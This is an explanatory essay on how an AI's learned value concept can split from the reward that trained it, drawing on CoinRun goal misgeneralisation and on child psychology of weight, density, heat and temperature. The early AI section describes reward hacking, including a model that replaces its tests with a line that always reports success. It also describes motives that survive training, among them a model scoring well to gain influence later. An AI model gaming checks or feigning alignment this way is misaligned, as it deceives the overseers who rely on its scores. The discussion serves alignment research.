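# How a learned value concept might come apart from the reward proxy that trained it

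## What does it mean for a value concept to come apart from the reward that trained it?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by scoring its behaviour with a number called the reward and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use them for game-playing agents and, after a first stage of training on text, for chatbots such as ChatGPT. They choose the reward to stand for something they want, such as a finished level or a helpful answer. Over many rounds, the program may form an internal notion of which outcomes are good. It is hard to tell what that notion picks out, because what the developers wanted and what earned reward usually coincide in training but can differ afterwards.

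The simplest version of the algorithm shows how little information the reward carries. In a situation $s$ the program picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. After an episode with total reward $R$, the algorithm changes $\theta$ by

$$\alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

for each action the program took. The gradient term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. $R$ is a single number that scales the step. If an agent earns 10 points for touching a coin that lies beside a wall, the algorithm receives the number 10, and it would have received the same number from a rule that paid for touching the wall. Two scoring rules that agree on every training episode produce the same updates and so, given the same random choices,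 the same agent. Practical algorithms are more elaborate, but this much holds for them too.

The intended value is what the designers wanted the system to care about. The reward proxy is the measurable signal that stands in for it during training. A value concept is an internal representation that the system uses to sort outcomes or actions as good or bad, and that influences what it does. The definition requires this influence because a system can represent many things that don't affect its choices. A conflict case is a situation in which two things that usually go together, such as the good and the rewarded, lead to different choices. The governing concept is the one that determines what the system chooses in that case.

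### The CoinRun agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent earns reward only by collecting the coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so an agent can practise on as many as its trainers like.

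In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

Counting how often an agent collects the coin is a poor way to detect that its learned value differs from the reward that trained it. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that switched at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the route. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Stronger evidence came from a level in which the agent had run past the coin and stood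 jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained by a different method went back and got the coin.

Does the rightward-running agent have a value concept? Langosco and colleagues looked at two parts of the system, the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor ran on through the wall all 114 times it got that far. So the system had learned two different substitutes for the coin, and the critic, the part that looks most like an evaluation, did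 not control where the agent went.

That result is a reason to use the word "concept" carefully. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define a goal by behaviour alone. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally. By that standard the CoinRun agent has the goal of moving right, even though it may have no value concept, only a strong tendency to press one button.

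### A correct reward and a proxy reward

In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and the game rewarded it for doing so. The agent instead learned a goal that only coincided with getting the coin during training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues such a goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task, since otherwise the failure is one of skill.

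A boat-racing agent trained by OpenAI failed in another way. Its reward was the game's score, which was supposed to stand for racing well. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes how the agent went around in circles to collect points, where almost any human player would have tried to finish the course. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more current example of a model that earns points when its code passes automatic tests, and replaces the tests with a line that always reports success.

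People often confuse these two situations because in both, an observer sees a capable agent doing the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues point out that one way to tell them apart is to look at the reward. The boat scores highly under the reward that trained it, while the CoinRun agent scores badly under its own.

Whether the reward is correct or only a proxy matters most for the effect of further training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. In those levels, going to the coin and going to the wall require different actions, and the reward correctly favors the coin. With a proxy reward, the same remedy backfires. Whenever the intended value and the proxy call for different actions in training, the agent is rewarded for following the proxy, because that is what the scoring rule measures.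 More varied training situations then give the agent more chances to find out where the measurement fails.

For example, a grader (the human or automatic process that scores a model's output) can penalise only the lies it detects. *Reward Function Design* notes that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. When the grader misses a lie, honesty conflicts with the reward proxy, and the reward always follows the proxy.

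In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that stopping training before an agent learns the flaws in its reward carries its own risk. He considers a hypothetical future system that learns much as the brain does. The longer this system learns from its reward, the more closely its motives fit the reward, errors included. If developers stop early, the system keeps motives it formed in a limited range of situations, and nothing determines how those motives should extend to new kinds of situations. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma. How severe it is for today's language models is a separate question, because they learn much of what they know about right and wrong from human text before any training on reward.

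### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model was trained on programming tasks in which code passed the tests if and only if it worked. The model is then given a task where it could pass by rewriting the tests. There are four possibilities.

- Good and rewarded are still one concept. The model has a single notion, something like "this code succeeds", and the new case fits it in one respect and not in another. What the model does may depend on which feature of the case happens to stand out.
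- The two have separated and the intended value governs. The model represents the difference between working and passing, and it tries to write code that works even if the tests then fail.
- The two have separated and reward governs. The model represents the same difference and rewrites the tests.
- Something else governs. This might be a habit, such as making the smallest edit that ends the task, or a further aim for which good scores are useful.

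A single choice does not show which of these is true. A model that rewrites the tests might be seeking reward, but it might equally have a notion of success that does not separate reward from the intended goal, or it might prefer small edits.

Shah and colleagues give a clear example of the last possibility, which is easy to neglect. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though the agent could observe the reward. The agent's path depended on its partner rather than on the correct order or the reward.

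An agent that knows about its reward does not automatically pursue it. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their brain's reward system would rate the drug as good, but their learned valuation rates it as bad, and they act on the learned valuation. The person would see this as prudence, but a programmer who wrote an agent's reward and expected the agent to follow it would lose control if the agent did the same.

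In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris ask which motives lead to behaviour that makes those motives survive training on a flawed reward. Three kinds do best. A model may seek reward itself, or something close to it. It may have a long-term goal of its own and score well in order to gain influence later. Or it may have a mix of narrower drives that together yield high scores on the tasks it encounters. All three can produce the same top-scoring behaviour, so the scores don't show which one a model has. The motives developers intended do slightly worse, because a model with them forgoes reward wherever the reward is mistaken.

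The intended value does not necessarily lose under these pressures. Mallen and Shlegeris stress that training does not push models all the way to the highest possible score. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying certain reward hacks, so training cannot have reinforced those hacks. Habits from human text, or a written statement of the intended character, may also give the intended motives a head start. Mallen and Shlegeris model these pressures rather than measure them, and their forecast depends on how strong the later reward training is relative to what came before. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives some sign of movement towards reward, describing the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and evaluation.

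### Knowing what is good and acting on it

A current language model can explain why keeping people permanently drugged would not count as making them happy. In that sense, it has learned what people mean by "happy". But this concept may not guide its choices, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that getting it to do so is the hard part.

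His argument, roughly, starts with developers who reward an AI for making people happy. In training it tells jokes and listens to people's troubles. It might be pursuing a concept of happiness that agrees with ours in ordinary cases but differs in extreme ones, which the AI can bring about only once it is powerful. Or it might never have pursued happiness, and its pleasant behaviour came from a balance of other drives that broke down when circumstances changed. Understanding human language better fixes neither problem. The AI can learn what people mean by "happiness" from watching and reading, but reward shapes what it pursues, and nothing guarantees that the two processes produce the same concept.

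Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky restate the conclusion on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they write that an AI would have to care about people "in precisely the right way" for people to get anything from it. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* they apply this to truth, writing that training an AI to seek truth is not a way to make it robustly care about truth.

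The argument shows that knowledge and motive can differ, but it provides less evidence of how often they will. When reward training begins, a language model already has a rich notion of what people call good, and reward might strengthen that notion's influence rather than create a competing one. The connection between knowledge and motive could be fairly common even if nothing guarantees it, and only experiments can show how common it is.

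An agent also cannot act on a distinction it does not draw. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that people's concepts shape their values and even limit what they can value. In their example, Alice wants coffee and would much prefer a family bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building. Alice does not realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows she can reach the bakery will conclude that she prefers fast food.

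The researchers turned this into a maze puzzle and compared two computer models that inferred preferences from the routes people took. The model that assumed full understanding was confident but wrong in the Alice case. The model that also considered what the walker might have failed to notice got it right, as did 70% of 100 human participants, compared with at least 98% in the three easier cases. The experiment supports the claim that observers misread an agent's values when they misjudge its concepts. It does not directly test the bolder claim about what an agent can value, and the researchers supplied the relevant concepts by hand. Applied here, the bolder claim implies that an agent with one concept for both the good and the rewarded cannot yet prefer either to the other, so developers who see it behave well may wrongly conclude that it prefers the good.

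### Why human concepts can supply only hypotheses

People sometimes hold a single concept that later splits into two. Children at one stage do not distinguish weight from density, and early experimenters on heat had no separate concept of temperature. Psychologists and historians have worked out what evidence shows that someone holds such an undivided concept and what leads them to give it up. We would want to know similar things about an AI trained by reward.

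Children and language models learn differently, though, in ways that could matter. A child learns by handling objects and arguing with adults, while a network changes when an algorithm adjusts its weights. A language model has also read millions of sentences in which people already distinguish what is right from what is rewarded, so it may never have lacked that distinction as a child does. Nor does using the same words as people show that a model has the same concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that followers of Aristotle and of Newton both spoke of "motion" but meant different things by it, and that it is unclear how training on human feedback alters a model's concepts, as opposed to its behaviour. Research on children and scientists can therefore suggest what an undivided value concept would look like in a machine and what might divide it, but only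 experiments on machines can establish whether any machine has one.

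## What is an undifferentiated concept, and what shows that someone has one?

Suppose an experimenter gives a five-year-old a small brass cylinder and a larger aluminium one that weighs more, and asks which is made of the heavier kind of stuff. Most five-year-olds will pick the aluminium. The same wrong answer could have several causes. The child may have no notion of density, and so answer about weight, the only heaviness they know. The child may understand density but misjudge these two pieces. Or the child may have one notion of heaviness that covers both weight and density, and may have applied it here as weight. The child has an undifferentiated concept only in the last case. An undifferentiated concept is a single concept that combines components that a later theory assigns to two distinct concepts.

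In differentiation, one parent concept gives way to two or more descendant concepts. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, compare this with the development of an embryo, where cells divide into descendants that keep some of the parent's properties and add specialised ones. Descent is harder to establish for concepts than for cells, which biologists can trace quite exactly. Psychologists have to explain what makes the parent concept a precursor of its descendants, and in what sense it lacked the distinction that came later.

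### Piaget's fused wholes and Kuhn's working concepts

The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder held that young children begin with a diffuse idea of quantity that does not distinguish size, weight and amount of matter. Some of the children they questioned thought that popcorn gets heavier when it pops because it gets bigger. Some thought that a ball of wax and a ball of clay would weigh the same if they were the same size. On this account, a young child's concept differs in kind from an adult's because it has no distinct parts until development separates them.

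The historian of science Thomas Kuhn denied that the undifferentiated concepts of past scientists were like this, and Smith and colleagues extend his view to children. For Kuhn, such a concept has distinct components that form a consistent whole within its own theory. Confusion arises only when someone applies the concept to a case where those components don't go together. That can happen to any concept in any theory, including the concepts that descend from an undifferentiated one, which may later turn out to combine things that need separating. An undifferentiated concept therefore works most of the time, and a person who has one is not muddled in general.

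Smith and colleagues raise a puzzle for this view themselves. If the components were distinct all along, we could say that the person always had two concepts and later learned more facts about them. They answer that the number of concepts depends on how people use the components within a theory, not on the components alone. People have two concepts if they explain one phenomenon by the first component and another by the second, have laws about either alone, and have a view about how the two are related. If they do none of these things, they have one concept.

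"Undifferentiated" has another sense that is easy to confuse with this one. Piaget, in *Physical world of the child* (1972), called speed an undifferentiated idea because it combines distance and time ($v = s/t$). Children grasp speed before they can measure distance or time. Even very young children say that a toy went faster if it started behind another and ended up in front. But speed is still a good concept after a child has learned about distance and time. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, makes a similar point about a two-year-old who cannot tell a collie from a poodle. The child's concept of a dog may well play the same role after the child learns the breeds. In the cases that interest Carey, by contrast, the parent concept has no role in the later theory.

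### Heat and temperature

Heat and temperature are such different quantities that it is hard to see how anyone could have a single concept of both. Heat is an extensive quantity, which means that amounts of it add up. Two cups of hot water contain twice the heat of one. Temperature is intensive and does not add up. Carey gives the example of pouring a cup of water at 80 degrees Fahrenheit into a cup at 100 degrees, which produces water at 90 degrees and not at 180. In modern notation, the heat $Q$ needed to warm a mass $m$ by $\Delta T$ degrees is

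$$Q = m\,c\,\Delta T$$

where $c$, the specific heat, differs from one substance to another. Melting a mass $m$ of ice takes a further amount of heat, $Q = mL$, during which the temperature does not rise at all. The constant $L$ is the latent heat. No broader physical quantity includes heat and temperature as its two varieties, so there is nothing in modern physics for a concept of both to be a concept of.

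In 1983 Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey tried to work out what such a concept could have been by studying the Academy of Florence, a seventeenth-century group that was the first to investigate thermal phenomena systematically. Carey reports that the Academy worked with a single thermal variable, "degree of heat", and related it to mechanical effects. Its notion of heat had both causal strength, which belongs with the modern idea of heat, and qualitative intensity, which belongs with temperature. In some passages "degree of heat" means what a modern reader would call temperature, and in others it means an amount of heat. The Academy did not measure the two separately or look for a relation between them.

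Joseph Black, a chemist working in Scotland in the mid-eighteenth century, distinguished heat from temperature. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, credits him with introducing the concepts of latent heat and heat capacity. Black used heat to explain some facts, such as how much of it snow must take in to become water. He used temperature to explain others, such as the point at which water freezes or boils, and he had laws that connected the two. Melting snow shows why he needed both concepts. It keeps taking in heat while its temperature stays the same, so someone with only the concept "degree of heat" would have reason to say both that the degree of heat is rising and that it is not.

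McCaskey (2020), in *The history of 'temperature'*, argues that historians have treated temperature as a side story to the history of heat or of the thermometer, and have therefore read modern meanings into old texts. He traces the word instead. He finds that people adopted it to talk about combinations of qualities, especially contrary ones, and that the usual view into the Renaissance and beyond was that hot and cold were two independent qualities. When thermometers arrived, people readily said that the instruments measured temperature, whatever we might think of their idea of it. People could also distinguish how hot a thing is from how hot it feels without an instrument. Potters judged their kilns by the colour of the clay, and cooks watched for water to boil.

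McCaskey's history partly complicates the Florentine example, because Smith and colleagues give felt hotness as an example of the temperature side of the old concept, and McCaskey shows that people had long been able to set feeling aside. But separating real from felt hotness is different from separating the amount of heat from its intensity, as Black did. A potter who judges heat by the colour of the clay rather than by how it feels is still tracking intensity, and may have no way to express the thought that a large kiln holds more heat than a small one glowing the same colour. McCaskey's evidence also concerns what people called temperature, while Wiser and Carey looked at what the Experimenters did with the quantity they called degree of heat. His history is a good reason to distrust the label "heat/temperature", which describes the old concept in terms that the people who held it did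 not have, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that they had one concept where Black had two.

Accounts also disagree somewhat about what mattered most in forming the modern concept of temperature. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits Black's work of about 1760 with making it possible to distinguish thermometers, which register how much hotter one thing is than another, from thermoscopes, which register only that it is hotter. McCaskey puts more weight on Fahrenheit's reliable instrument and on William Thomson's later effort to turn the degree into a true unit of measurement. If he is right, the concept of temperature still needed much development after Black had separated it from heat.

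### Two rival readings, and how to exclude them

When someone seems to confuse two things, the evidence usually fits at least two explanations besides an undifferentiated concept. The person may have only one of the two concepts, or may have both but believe that the two quantities are proportional and use one as a stand-in for the other. Carey describes how the second could have happened with heat and temperature. Before Black, scientists might have believed that a fixed amount of heat always raises the temperature of a fixed mass by the same amount. They would then have written as if heat and temperature were interchangeable while knowing that they were different.

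Piaget and Inhelder slid between these descriptions. In some passages they wrote that children fuse size and weight, and in others that children think weight is proportional to size. Smith and colleagues point out that both cannot be true of the same child at the same time, because nobody can believe that two things are proportional without having a concept of each. They set out what one should find if a person really has one undifferentiated concept:

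- In no identifiable kind of situation does the person apply one component separately and systematically.
- In some situations the person applies both components to the same phenomena, in no consistent way. To someone who has the later concepts, this looks like confusion.
- The person never connects one component on its own to other concepts in the theory.
- The person has no explicit beliefs about how the components are related.

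Inconsistent use of both components counts against absence. If a child had no trace of density, no task should get the child to judge how heavy something is for its size. Proportionality is less likely if the person has no beliefs relating the components, or if no situation reliably brings out one of them. For example, someone who uses size as a stand-in for weight should stop once they can hold the objects and feel which is heavier.

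Most of these conditions are negative, which is a weakness. An old text may not say how heat and temperature are related because its authors had only one concept, or because the question never came up. Carey's case for the Florentines is fairly strong because the Experimenters studied thermal phenomena systematically and had every opportunity to measure the two separately, but it still depends on what their texts leave out. Researchers studying living children can ask them further questions.

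### Weight and density in 78 children

Smith and colleagues tested 18 children at each of ages three, four and five, 12 aged six or seven, and 12 aged eight or nine. Almost every task mixed easy items with critical ones, on which judging by one of the two quantities gave a different answer from judging by the other. Critical items serve the same purpose as the conflict cases in the previous section.

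The researchers started with size and weight, which Piaget and Inhelder had thought were fused. Children held cubes, some small but heavy and others large but light, and predicted which would fit into a small box and which would make a foam rubber bridge collapse. They made only 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. Judging weight was harder, but size did not mislead them. On the bridge task they made errors on 10% of the critical items and 14% of the easy ones, the reverse of what a fused concept would produce. When the researchers asked in words which of two cylinders was heavier, 89% of the errors were answers that the two weighed the same, mostly because the children could not feel small differences. Even three-year-olds had separate concepts of size and weight.

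Piaget's children matched the wax and clay balls by size because they used size as a rough guide to weight when they had nothing better. Smith and colleagues ran a version of his task and got the same result. They asked children to find the piece of aluminium that weighed as much as a given piece of steel, without lifting anything, and those aged three to seven chose the piece of the same size more often than chance. Yet at the start of the wax and clay problems, when the children could still pick the balls up, 78% wanted to do so before answering and only 13% guessed from size. So Piaget had found separate concepts of size and weight and a crude belief connecting them. This is close to the proportionality reading, except that the children did not think the connection was exact.

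The results for density were different. To a child, density can only mean being heavy for its size, so the researchers looked for any sign of that idea. In one task, they first taught each child to sort pieces of metal into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family", using pairs of equal size. The child then sorted ten new blocks, one at a time, all covered in yellow paper to hide the metal. The smallest steel block weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium one 300 grams, so a child who sorted by weight alone would put some blocks in the wrong family. In a second task, the child held a steel block and a heavier aluminium one and said which was steel. In a third, the researchers used uncovered cylinders of wood, aluminium and brass, and asked whether one was "made of a heavier kind of stuff".

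On the sorting task, 61% of three-year-olds and 61% of four-year-olds sorted purely by weight. Among five-year-olds, 28% sorted purely by weight and 50% mixed weight and density, allowing for size with some blocks but not others. Of the six- and seven-year-olds, 58% mixed the two and the rest sorted by density. The direct comparison was harder at every age, with 89% of four-year-olds, 67% of five-year-olds, and 17% of eight- and nine-year-olds judging by weight both times.

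Smith and colleagues then combined the three tasks and classified each child. In numbers of children, their results come to this:

| Age | Children tested | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Weight and density mixed | Density distinct from weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The researchers infer three stages. The youngest children have a concept of weight that is based on how heavy things feel and does not include density. Later, the same concept also comes to include "heavy for its size", making it an undifferentiated weight/density concept. Finally, the child has separate concepts of weight and density. Piaget had expected the undifferentiated concept to come first.

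According to Smith and colleagues, a child can add density to weight without noticing that it is something new because heaviness always involves a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a suitcase can be heavy for a child but not for an adult. "Heavy for its size" looks like one more comparison of the same sort. Children at this stage also think of steel mainly as large steel objects, so to them "steel is heavy" is the same type of remark as "tables are heavy", and one idea of heaviness seems enough for both.

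### Is the mixed group real?

The case for an undifferentiated concept depends on the middle column of the table, but a child might easily end up in that column by guessing. On the sorting task, a child could count as mixed by getting one critical block right and another wrong.

The order in which the blocks appeared gives the strongest evidence that children with a mixed pattern sometimes judged heaviness for size, while children who sorted by weight alone did not. It is easier to notice that a small block is surprisingly heavy just after holding a light one of about the same size. When children with a mixed pattern sorted a critical block correctly, a helpful comparison of this kind had come an average of 1.8 blocks earlier, compared with 3.1 when they sorted one incorrectly. For children who sorted by weight alone, the figures were nearly the same, at 2.4 and 2.5.

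The mixed children's errors are hard to explain if they had a proper concept of density and lacked only skill at calculating. The direct comparison does demand a lot, because the child has to reason that the aluminium block is heavier, but not by enough given how much bigger it is. The uncovered cylinders should have been easier for anyone who understood density, because the child could see which material was which and had just learned how the materials compared at equal size. Seeing the materials did help the eight- and nine-year-olds, 75% of whom made no errors, against 33% on the direct comparison. It did not help the younger children, who mostly went back to judging by weight.

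Density also seemed to influence children's judgments of weight, although the reverse was more common. When the researchers asked only which of two cylinders was heavier, 11 children gave answers that suggested this influence, such as choosing the smaller, denser cylinder when the larger one weighed more. Eight of the 11 belonged to the mixed group. Seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session and had sometimes judged heaviness for size in it. The earlier task had apparently made heaviness for size the more prominent component of their concept, and it remained so when the question changed. A single answer from such a child therefore reflects the preceding task more than any settled view of heaviness.

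The evidence for the sequence is weaker than the evidence that the mixed group exists. Half of the three- and four-year-olds already showed mixed patterns, so the stage of pure weight describes only the other half. The researchers also tested different children at each age, so they did not see any child move from one stage to the next. The older groups had only 12 children each.

Interviews with some of the same children support the claim that a wider theory was changing too. Three-quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of styrofoam weighs nothing, often because it didn't feel like it weighed anything. Three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said that it weighs a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. In another task, the researchers repeatedly halved a block of clay and a lighter block of playdough of the same size. Half of the oldest children, but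 none of the four-year-olds, thought the clay piece would always be heavier. The older children had come to see weight as a property of matter, rather than just how heavy something feels.

### Could false beliefs explain it instead?

Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, argues that psychologists are too quick to credit children with concepts unlike ours when false beliefs would explain the same remarks. His examples come from Carey's work on how children understand living things. In one, a four-year-old agreed that dogs have baby dogs but said that worms have only "short worms". He explained that babies are small and helpless and need looking after. Small worms can apparently do whatever big worms can. Carey takes this as a sign that the boy's concept of a baby differs from an adult's. Khalidi replies that the boy may have our concept and wrongly believe that worms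 have no babies.

That seems a fair reading of the worm example, but Khalidi allows that another of Carey's examples may need a different treatment. A three-year-old remarked how funny it was that statues aren't alive but you can still see them. When Carey asked why that was funny, the child answered that Grandpa was dead and you couldn't see him. Khalidi accepts that it may be impossible to say whether the child means "no longer living" or "never alive", and that we might have to coin a new word for the child's concept. He objects more broadly to Carey's suggestion that whole clusters of children's concepts can't be translated into adult language. Even if he is right about that, a few of those concepts could still be undifferentiated.

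The children with steel and aluminium blocks look more like the child with the statues. If they had the adult concept of weight and some false beliefs about metals, their mistakes should have fit those beliefs in every task. Instead, their answers changed with how the task presented the blocks and what they had been doing a few minutes before.

### Are children like scientists?

The discussion so far has treated members of a seventeenth-century academy and nursery-school children as comparable. Greiffenhagen and Sherman (2008), in *Kuhn and conceptual change*, argue that the comparison is unsound. Their main targets are researchers in science education who treat a pupil's progress in class as a small scientific revolution. They point out that Kuhn was writing about communities, whereas Piaget studied individual minds. Copernicus thought he was making a modest alteration to the old astronomy,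 and his view won few converts for almost a century after his death. Astronomy could therefore undergo a revolution without any single astronomer undergoing one. Each of Piaget's stages also includes everything in the earlier stages, while Kuhn held that a new theory can lose the ability to explain things the old one explained.

Kuhn's remarks both support and caution against comparing children's conceptual development with the history of science. He said that Piaget's interviews with children had taught him how to question dead scientists, but later warned that applying terms such as "gestalt switch" to groups rather than individuals was a damaging metaphor. Piaget also complicates the comparison. In *Physical world of the child*, he reported that children often acquire ideas in a different order from the historical one. They can draw one circle inside, outside or touching another before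 they can copy a square, although mathematicians recognised the importance of such relations only in the nineteenth century, long after Euclid.

Carey has a good reply, at least to the point about communities. Her subject is the individual mind. In *Concept Innateness Concept Continuity and Bootstrapping* (2011) she describes her book *The Origin of Concepts* as being about mental representations, how they arise and how they get their meanings. She and her colleagues took from Kuhn an account of what it is to have one concept and not two, and did not need his account of how a profession changes its views. They tested the idea on children directly, so the results with the yellow blocks would stand even if Kuhn had been wrong about revolutions in physics. If anything, the point about communities is a bigger problem for the historical half of the comparison. A group's writings can look undifferentiated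 because different members meant different things by the same word, and nobody can now test the Experimenters to see whether they did.

The reply does not cover everything Carey has claimed. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (2000) she calls the elementary school child "a theory-bound thinker, just like the scientist", and the comparison with the scientist is hard to defend. Smith and colleagues were more careful. They noted that scientists set out to build theories and plan experiments to test them, whereas children are much less aware of theorising. They also said that they could not explain the mechanism of differentiation and did not know whether it is the same in children and scientists. So we cannot yet use evidence about what made Black separate heat from temperature to explain what makes a child separate weight from density.

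Greiffenhagen and Sherman also raise a more fundamental objection. They doubt that a child's everyday knowledge is a theory, or that it competes with what science teachers say. The test for having one concept or two depends on the part each component plays in a theory, so if the child has no theory, there may be nothing to test. Smith and colleagues took it as a working assumption that preschoolers have something like theories, and proposed to judge the assumption by whether they could reconstruct one. They largely succeeded. The children expected heavy things to crush bridges, thought that steel things were heavier than aluminium ones, and in some cases held that dark things weigh more than shiny ones. These beliefs may not deserve to be called a theory, but the tests require only that a child predicts and explains regularly enough for an observer to see which component the child is using,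 and most of these children did.

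## What makes children and scientists split one concept into two?

In 1985 Smith and colleagues described how children's concept of weight changed, but could not say what caused the change. Some researchers point to situations where the old concept gives contradictory answers, and others to new observations, to symbols and models that learners can use before they fully understand them, or to the growth of general mental abilities. These explanations can all be partly right.

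### Cases where the old concept contradicts itself

In his essay "A Function for Thought Experiments", Thomas Kuhn drew on Piaget's studies of toy cars to argue that young children use the word "faster" both for the car that arrives first and for the car that seems to move more quickly. Suppose a blue car sets off first, and a red one starts later, moves visibly more quickly, and reaches the end of the table just behind it. A child judging by arrival will say the blue car is faster, while a child judging by apparent speed will say the red one is. Kuhn argued that a race like this can make children notice that they use both criteria.

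Kuhn thought that Galileo had done the same for adults. Carey also uses Galileo as an example of differentiation, because he divided a general concept of speed into average and instantaneous velocity. Galileo's case involves two bodies that start from the same height, one falling straight down and the other sliding down a frictionless ramp. If the height is 5 metres, the ramp is 10 metres long, and the acceleration of a falling body is rounded to 10 metres per second every second, the falling body lands after 1 second. The sliding body speeds up half as quickly and takes 2 seconds.

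Which is faster? The falling body seems to be, because it lands first. By the time it lands, the other has covered only 2.5 metres. But we could also divide the length of each journey by the time it took:

$$\frac{5\ \text{m}}{1\ \text{s}} = \frac{10\ \text{m}}{2\ \text{s}} = 5\ \text{m/s}$$

By this measure the two are equally fast. They also reach the bottom at the same speed, 10 metres per second. Someone with a single concept of speed therefore has good reasons to say both that the falling body is faster and that it is not. The contradiction disappears once we distinguish speed at an instant from average speed over a stated stretch. One second after the start, the falling body is moving at 10 metres per second and the sliding one at 5. Their average speeds also differ over that first second but are the same over the whole descent.

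People can find the contradiction without building the ramp. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, Kuhn claims that thought experiments can show people that nature does not fit their expectations and suggest how to revise both the expectations and the theory. If everything moved at a constant speed, average and instantaneous speed would always be equal, and a single concept covering both would never mislead anyone.

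But a learner can meet a conflict case without noticing the conflict. In *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist* (2022), Carey describes her doctoral experiment with about 50 children aged five and a half to six and a half, who all believed that pouring a drink into a thinner glass made more of it. They agreed that the larger of two drinks takes longer to finish. Each child then made one glass of Coke three times as full as another, and Carey poured the smaller amount into a very thin glass. The children said that the thin glass now held more, and she let them check by drinking.

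Most of them did not notice that the drinking had proved them wrong. Some said it had proved them right, and others changed their answer without comment. About 20% were surprised, asked to try again, and worked out that the thin glass only made the drink look larger. Carey found that children were more likely to learn if they had earlier distinguished how much juice there was from how it looked, when describing two glasses to a "blind person" in the next room. She never published the experiment and calls it juvenilia, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the conflict mainly helped children who had already begun to draw the distinction.

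Explaining the distinction may not help much either. Carey's daughter Eliza was the three-year-old who thought it funny that statues aren't alive but you can still see them. In *Theories of Development*, Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev report that Carey then explained that animals and plants are alive and so can die, whereas statues, tables and chairs were never alive. Eliza agreed that it was funny, because tables and chairs are not alive and we can still see them. She had noticed a contradiction, but she understood the explanation using the same concept that had caused the contradiction.

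### Do real experiments work better than imagined ones?

Carey describes a conflict case that teachers can use with older elementary school children. The teacher asks them to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, half a grain, half of that, and so on. Most will agree that the pieces eventually weigh nothing. The teacher then asks how a pile that weighs 2 grams can be made entirely of pieces that weigh 0 grams. Any number of zeros adds up to zero, so either the pile weighs nothing or every piece weighs something.

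*Young children learn equally from real and thought experiments* (Bascandziev and Carey, 2022) tested whether 119 children, mostly six and seven years old, could learn that a single grain of rice has weight. Both experiments used a card balanced on a narrow support made of popsicle sticks. In the real experiment, a researcher put grains on one side of the card until it toppled. This took an average of nine grains when the support was six sticks wide, four when it was three sticks wide, and always one when it was a single stick. In the thought experiment, children saw the card and the supports but only imagined adding the rice.

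The children who imagined the rice gave average estimates of about 17, 9 and 3 grains. These were too high, but they correctly fell as the support got narrower. For the single stick, 51 of the 60 children said one grain would be enough, though more than half of the group had just said that a grain of rice weighs nothing. They apparently knew from experience how such a card would behave but had not connected this with what they said about weight.

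Both methods changed many children's answers, and by about the same amount:

| Does a grain of rice weigh anything? | Thought experiment (60 children) | Real experiment (59 children) |
|---|---|---|
| No before, yes after | 25 | 24 |
| Yes both times | 23 | 24 |
| No both times | 7 | 10 |
| Yes before, no after | 5 | 1 |

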